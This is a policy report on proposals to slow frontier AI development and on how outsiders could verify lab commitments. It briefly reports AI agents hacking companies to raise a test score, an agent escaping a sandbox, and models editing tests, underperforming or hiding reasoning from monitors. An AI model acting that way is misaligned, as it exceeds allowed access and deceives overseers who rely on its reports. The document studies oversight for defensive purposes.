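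Plan A differs from the slowdown in AI 2027 in more than length. It lasts about ten years instead of four months, and it starts because progress is too fast, before anyone has caught a model scheming. It stops at a level where containment should still work, while OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 only after it has surpassed every human researcher. Under Plan A, both countries slow down together, so neither has to use up a lead. Plan A also spreads AI among many companies, whereas the slowdown in AI 2027 combines them into one. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", but in AI 2027 the public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak.

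### Why 2040 and not later

Alexander's main reason for the plan's deadline, even though more time seems safer, is that agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted only a few years before the United States left it. Algorithms and chips also improve, until a small hidden cluster could train a dangerous model. A long delay also prolongs other risks that advanced AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

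The remaining 1.5 percent of chips also limits how long the pause can last. Alexander reports that if China or the United States secretly used that much computing power to develop AI, the project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An agreement in 2029 would leave enough time to reach 2040 only if this estimate is about right. If a secret project needed five years, it could gain that advantage before the planned pause began. *Additional research for Plan A* describes "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and different intuitions within the team.

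### What critics think of Plan A

Several objections concern whether progress would stay slow. A reader of Mowshowitz's article argues that millions of expert-level AI systems could not work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. To prevent this, the plan would have inspectors monitor what the data centres were doing and stop prohibited research. But, as with a waiting period, the inspectors would have to distinguish prohibited research from permitted safety work.

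Another commenter, in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks researchers could discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI would run on modest hardware, and that publishing all research would then spread the discovery to everyone. Someone pointed out in reply that Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks. But openness would also give any secret project the latest ideas.

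Another proposal in the same discussion would restrict computing power heavily and put less emphasis on limiting algorithms, whereas Plan A lets computing power grow while holding algorithms back. If AI research needs large experiments, a chip shortage would slow it without anyone having to inspect the research. The proponent of restricting computing power thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

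Tom Davidson worries about the compute overhang if the agreement collapsed. To address this, the authors propose that each side be able to destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. This would work only if each side could still reach the other's chips during a crisis, when both would have strong reasons to disable the mechanism.

The politics may be harder than the technology. Some critics expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind the United States, and expect the United States to insist on keeping its lead. Mowshowitz thinks an agreement would be difficult but points out that governments have often signed treaties that looked impossible shortly before. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, objects that it mixes hopes with forecasts, so readers can't easily tell what the authors recommend from what they expect. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, responded by pointing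 to a supplement that separates the two.

The writer Ramez Naam calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian", although he accepts that the authors mean to prevent authoritarianism. Part of the disagreement is about how far monitoring would have to reach. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments could leave ordinary devices alone, since training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. This argument is weaker for the late 2030s, when better algorithms may need far less computing power.

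Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries instead that Plan A is not strict enough. He expects people who use AI systems for alignment research to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks the plan's best chance is to produce evidence alarming enough that governments shut down AI development altogether. The authors think a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for, but one reply in the discussion of their announcement concedes that it "might even be better than Plan A".

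Many other critics think the plan would sacrifice a lot to address a danger that may never arise. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure who is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extreme pandemic, that would make sceptics much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already passed several supposed red lines without stopping. The suggested triggers would also come late in the automation of AI research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research is already several times faster than before while the public still has access to nothing better than Agent-1.

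An agreement with China could take years, if it comes at all. In August 2026, a month after publishing Plan A, the AI Futures Project made tentative proposals for regulation that the United States could adopt on its own. These proposals, described earlier, include a wait of perhaps nine months before a new model may assist AI research.

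## What slowdowns have companies and their staff proposed or begun?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some of their training, and leaders of both companies had called for a slower pace. But neither had accepted a limit that an outsider could enforce. Only one of their steps, a 14-day wait at Anthropic, restricts how a company may use its newest models for research.

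### From a request for tools to the first pauses

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the slowness of political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, someone has to build the means of slowing AI development well before they are needed.

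OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. The incident led to the dispute over OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold and made the question of slowing down more urgent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

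The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared a week later. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

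The letter restricts nothing and names no trigger, so people could sign it whether they expected to need the tools next year or never. In its statement of support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI places the need "at some point in the future". Within a month, on August 20, Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was already slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns.

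On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's figure that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

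Later that month, Amodei (2026) published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason he gave was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

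Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. As of September, Anthropic had committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch its research but does not require the company to slow it. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

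On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the United States to lead work on shared international standards. It repeated the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also thinks no company should let AI build its own successors without human intervention. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both reject fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, while both automate their research.

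A company can keep people in the loop with or without slowing research much. It could have one executive sign off on each new generation of models, which might take an afternoon. Or it could have people read the results of every experiment before the next one starts, which would slow research down enormously.

Two days after the statement, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). That month, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment used in training. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

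This kind of pause begins only after something has gone wrong, so it is easy to justify inside the company, but its timing depends on chance. It also seems not to have slowed OpenAI for long. On November 22, the company published data on an internal model newer than any it had released.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Anthropic went further than it had in September by restricting some of its own work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps the company had taken towards them.

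Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the run was due to start in November, and that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of its alignment work. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security, and paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it introduced a 14-day waiting period before using a frontier-advancing model to improve future models.

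| Step | What it restricts | When it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of one training run | January, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress | Experiments, work on existing models, all use of them |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days after the wait begins | Training new models; research with older ones |
| Release pause | Public access to new frontier models | When Anthropic judges that its safeguards have kept up | Internal deployment |
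| Staff transfer | The people available for capabilities work | When Anthropic moves them back | Capabilities work by other staff and by AI |

Anthropic decides when each of these begins and ends. Only the 14-day wait has a standing trigger, which is a new model that advances the frontier. The others depend on management's judgment. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that no incident caused the delay and that the company undertook it "proactively". Delaying before an incident is better than waiting for an agent to escape, because it doesn't use up warning time, but nobody outside Anthropic can predict when it would do so again. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory in January,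 though Anthropic also decides what counts as satisfactory.

The six-week delay attracted the most headlines, but it probably slows research the least. Research continues during those weeks, so the run will start with better methods. If training efficiency keeps doubling every four and a half months, six weeks of research would reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about a fifth. A three-month run would then be roughly 17 days shorter, and the model would arrive about 25 days late instead of 42. Meanwhile, Anthropic could do experiments on the chips reserved for the run.

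In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect on dangerous capabilities as a whole. The median delay was only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates it. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of acceleration, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

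These medians come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they make sense because the pretraining delay happens once, while the wait recurs with each new model. Two to four weeks is also close to the 28 days that four such waits added in the earlier example, where researchers kept working with older models.

The effect of the staff transfer is harder to quantify. Moving staff slows capabilities work only to the extent that AI cannot replace them, but it also adds people to the work the delay is meant to make time for. Without the transfer, a delay could easily end with a better training recipe but the same problems still unsolved.

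### Why holding back a release need not slow research

Pausing a model's release does not stop the company from using it internally. The pause may even help the company's researchers by freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers.

Even with the delay and the release pause, Anthropic had a much stronger model for internal use than the one it was selling. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that the company published on December 4, four days after the announcement, include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the public could use. It must be a different, earlier model than the one Anthropic delayed, because the delayed pretraining run had not started.

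A release pause reduces misuse by outsiders and costs the company revenue. It may also reduce the pressure on rivals to respond with their own launches. But if research is running at twice its former pace, a two-month pause hides about as much progress as four months used to bring, unless the company reports on its internal models in some other way. Publishing the charts was a step toward such reporting.

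### What the 14-day wait covers

How much the wait slows research depends on which models have to wait and what they may not do in the meantime, and Anthropic itself applies the definitions of both.

Amodei's version for legislation would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. If this meant a model that scores at least five points more than its predecessor on a capability index, a company could introduce a new internal model every five weeks, each three points better than the last. None of these models would have to wait, yet the company would gain about 30 points a year, which is as fast as Anthropic has recently been improving.

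Comparing each version with the last one that went through a wait would mostly fix this. The second version would then be six points ahead and would have to wait, as would every second version after it. But a company could still improve its old model's tools and instructions and argue that it had not made a new model. Lifland's calculation for a longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

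The computing power used to train a model would not be a reliable test of whether a slowdown should cover it. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed them.

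The second definition is even harder. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters training data and making the calculations on their chips more efficient. Both jobs improve the next model, so a strict reading of the wait would forbid these uses for 14 days. A loose reading would forbid little except using models to design the successor itself.

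Safety research is the hardest case, because much of it also improves capabilities. Pachocki gives two examples from OpenAI's history. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, came out of alignment work and was key to making early AI assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only through advances that also made models far better at solving problems. If a new model discovered a technique like reinforcement learning from human feedback while working on alignment during its wait, Anthropic would have to decide whether to use it.

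Banning the use of new models for any research would avoid these decisions, but alignment researchers would then have to work without the best available model for two weeks. It is probably more reasonable to allow a short list of safety tasks and publish each exception. Since Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, its most useful result might be a record of the borderline cases.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

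On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed a rule for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and think every frontier developer should be willing to make that commitment.

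This is a capability limit, so in principle it applies to internal models as well as public ones. It would also work in stages, so no one has to set a final ceiling now. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition is sensible because monitoring would give people the first sign of misalignment.

But as Constantin points out, OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no consequence for a company that passes the limit without safeguards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because it does name a measure and a condition for going past the limit. As it stands, though, OpenAI and its rivals could follow the proposal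 without changing anything they do.

OpenAI says one company should not set these numbers for everyone. It wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and thinks society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These reasons explain why OpenAI did not propose a permanent ceiling, but not why it could not suggest a provisional first limit for itself.

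### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice, every possible piece of a word). The higher the probabilities it assigns to the words that actually come next, the lower its perplexity.

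If a model gives the three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely choices per word that would give the same product. Here it is 4, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which have a product of 1/16 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

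In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the exchange and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, for example. But he found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

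The biggest problem with limiting loss is that loss measures only pretraining. Most of a model's skill at solving problems and writing code may come from the reinforcement learning that follows, which the limit would not cover. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists some of his figures for OpenAI's models, which measure capability on the same index that METR used to assess Anthropic.

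| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. That rise equals nearly a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before its recent acceleration. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

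Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. Companies usually want a benchmark to make their model look better than it is, but under a limit they would want it to look worse, which may be easier. Even if companies report honestly, each measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall but not the values themselves. A loss of 0.87 may mean quite different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a common limit would first need a common test.

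He also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki warned in his September essay that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn, under enough training towards very hard goals, to change those thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. A company that had reached its loss limit would have a strong reason to do more of this kind of training.

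Pachocki's essay also provides a better case for perplexity than Kaplan's figures suggest. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down, so this kind of monitoring misses more of their thinking. If a limit is meant to keep models monitorable, perplexity tracks part of the problem that a general capability score would miss. This makes it a reasonable warning sign for monitoring, but a poor measure of capability or the pace of research.

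Kaplan instead suggests combining several measures, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most relevant to a slowdown aimed at automated research, but OpenAI's yardstick omits it, and developers currently measure it less well, and later, than the other two. A combination is harder to manipulate than a single number, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict, as they do for o3 and GPT-4.5.

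### Are the steps too small, or self-serving?

There are plausible selfish motives for all this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, while the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. A pause that pleases investors and quietens critics doesn't seem like much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's choice of measure could also be self-interested. It argues against relying on a limit on loss, and such a limit might constrain it fairly soon, because its November internal model had a much lower loss than its predecessors.

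None of this is strong evidence about motives. Investors may have thought that better security was worth six weeks, or that losing six weeks would matter very little. Whether Kaplan's objections are right doesn't depend on what Anthropic stands to gain, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support him. Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. OpenAI points to the competitive disadvantage from its September pause. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders judge the size of these losses.

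Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic criticism that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by appealing to a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them, partly to attract the same recruits. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but in his view Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence in return for spreading safeguards that wouldn't work. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

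The complaint about size is easier to check because Amodei has said how much time he wants. In September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait gains two to four weeks and the pretraining delay two or three days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

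Amodei calls Anthropic's measures first steps. The company has an obvious reason to impose a 14-day wait on itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone, since it would lose more of its lead if it alone had to wait longer. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice, but he does not expect a year or two to be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would change its mind.

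## Can outsiders verify that a developer has slowed down?

The public has to take Anthropic's word that its researchers keep to the 14-day wait, and OpenAI's that its September pause set the company back at all. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would want evidence. Depending on the kind of slowdown, it might need to confirm that no large training run has started, that a new model isn't doing capability research (work meant to make models more capable), or that overall progress has slowed.

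Large training runs are the easiest to observe because they need so much hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 chips, which draw around 45 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. Buying the chips, housing them and supplying the electricity all leave evidence.

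Outsiders can't easily see whether a developer is using a model for AI research. The same model on the same chips can write software for a customer in the morning and improve the developer's training code in the afternoon, and the building would look the same from outside. To tell these uses apart, an auditor has to know who sent each request and what it was for.

The pace of progress is even harder to check, because nobody can observe it at a single moment. An outsider has to estimate a trend from several models, some of them unreleased, and compare it with the trend that would have occurred without the slowdown. A flatter trend might mean that the company kept its promise, or that it ran short of chips, had a few bad ideas or made its models underperform on the tests. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup at Anthropic by a factor of 1.3 or 3, so its estimate could not have shown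 whether the company was obeying a cap of 2.

### What the records inside a company can show

The software that runs a computing cluster records which job used which chips and for how long, so an auditor can check whether the declared jobs account for all the available chip time. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. If declared jobs account for 92 percent, the remaining 720,000 chip-days would be enough for a quarter of the 10^26 run in the example above. Broken and idle chips might explain the gap, so the auditor would compare it with repair records and electricity bills.

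Logs of model use can include the account that made a request, the model's output and the files the model changed. They could show that a new model rewrote part of a training program on day five of a 14-day wait. An auditor would miss a researcher who asked the model for advice through an ordinary customer account, unless the auditor could also see the logs for customer accounts.

Experiment records contain the code, data, settings and results of each run, so a reviewer can trace the experiments that contributed to the next model. But activity counts are a poor measure of how fast research is moving. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis. A company and its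 rivals are unlikely to agree on how to interpret a simple record if evaluators at one organisation can't.

Interviews help evaluators interpret ambiguous evidence. Staff can explain why somebody restarted a job or which experiments mattered, and an evaluator can question two people separately and compare their answers. But staff can also be mistaken, or mislead the evaluator out of loyalty to their employer.

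Benchmark scores show what unreleased models can do, but checking compliance with a capability limit requires evidence that they lack certain abilities. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the results to set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Under a capability limit, the developer providing that information would have the most to gain from a low estimate.

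Any one of these records is fairly easy to falsify, but falsifying all of them consistently is much harder. To hide a training run, a developer would have to keep it out of the cluster records, the electricity bills and the experiment database, and the people who worked on it would have to keep quiet. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions behind the review's conclusions, then followed up on some answers in writing and in calls. METR did not expect its methods at the time to withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. That weakness would be a serious problem when verifying a slowdown that cost a company billions of dollars, though it mattered little in a voluntary review.

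### When safety research looks like capability research

Even complete and honest records may not show whether a company has broken a rule against using a new model for capability research. Suppose a coding model has learned during training to cheat by editing tests so that a broken program passes, instead of fixing the program. A safety researcher asks the company's newest model to write tests that nobody can edit, then tries them in 50 short training runs, each on 64 chips for a day. Cheating falls from 12 percent of attempts to 1 percent. The trained model also gets better at real programming, because training now rewards only programs that work.

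Someone who only wanted a better programming model would have made the same request, changed the same files and launched the same 50 runs, so the records would look identical. Asking the researcher about their purpose wouldn't help much either, because the experiment serves both purposes.

A company could let a new model do safety work during its waiting period but keep the resulting code and data out of the next model's training until the wait ends. Evaluators could check this by comparing the next model's training code with the files the earlier model wrote. But researchers would still remember what worked and could rewrite a short piece of code themselves.

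A company could also allow only work that studies a finished model, such as looking for signs of deception or testing whether monitors catch it, and forbid anything that changes how models are trained. This rule is much easier to check. The drawback is that many alignment methods are training methods, so researchers would have to develop them with older models.

Evaluators couldn't read every exempt job, so they would have to sample them. If a tenth of the jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. If only one job in a hundred did, the sample would miss them all about 37 percent of the time. Sampling can therefore catch a company that ignores the rule routinely, but probably not one that breaks it once for an important discovery.

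### What METR could see at Anthropic, and what it could publish

This kind of checking requires independent evaluators inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about safety would help attackers or competitors if published. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence privately and publish their conclusions.

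*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive information.

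This is much more than evaluators had before. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Brinsa reports that for the assessment of research speed that ended in October, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

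The extra access let METR see the scores of unreleased models, the dates when staff could first use them, and the private version of Anthropic's August report. An outsider would need these kinds of evidence to enforce a limit on the pace of development.

Readers of METR's report learned much less. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

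Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. In its 2025 sabotage review, METR found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable after considering their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and their importance to any disagreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents operating without permission, says no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where indicated.

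A limit on the pace of research will run into trade secrets far more often than a pause on training, probably because the two require different evidence. The best evidence about research speed is new algorithms, gains in training efficiency and forecasts for the next model, which competitors would also most like to see. For a pause, the main evidence is how many chips were busy. One remedy would be to let a government agency or a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one group's reading of it.

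Independence is also a matter of degree. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it access to their models without charge. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has some reason not to annoy the company in the current one. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure.

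Developers also have reason to worry about giving evaluators access, because an evaluator that works with several rivals holds secrets from all of them and is an attractive target for attackers. In an August 2026 security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models that March. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it regarded both as near misses. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's equipment, but this also lets the developer watch what they are doing.

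### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain the rules for such conversations can be. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises the first report of the dispute, published by the *Wall Street Journal* on October 1. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what they had shared or with whom.

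The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. The letter says that Balesni was working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

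OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust but gave no further details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who sends secrets to an outside group, even a well-meaning one. But the researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen whoever is right. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an evaluator, but not exactly why, has a strong reason to say as little as possible. A company could reduce this fear by listing in writing the questions staff may answer and promising not to punish truthful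 answers to them.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Six weeks after the dismissals became public, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for providing a secure workspace, resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Sam Altman had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

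Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, or to align their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers Goodfire's work close to contract work, but welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

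Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer told an evaluator that a new model had done capability research during a waiting period, the evaluator would have to find evidence in the logs, get OpenAI to confirm it, or publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it makes interviews much less useful for exposing a violation.

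Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly how the conditions limit its work. These limits were a concern by December 4. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

None of the four assessments measures how fast OpenAI's research is moving or checks whether it keeps a promise to slow down. They could still increase warning time by revealing the first sign of misalignment sooner.

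### Checks between rival states

Anthropic invited METR in, but the United States and China would each have to assume that the other might cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to check both that a state has accurately described its declared uses of AI chips and that it has no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres.

A chip registry helps with hidden data centres. It would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and track its owner and location, so that inspectors could visit a site and count the chips. But registries are never complete. The AI Futures Project hopes to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A. If there were 20 million advanced chips in the world, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, more than nine times the number needed for the 10^26 run in the earlier example.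 Governments would still need intelligence agencies to look for places where many of the missing chips had been gathered.

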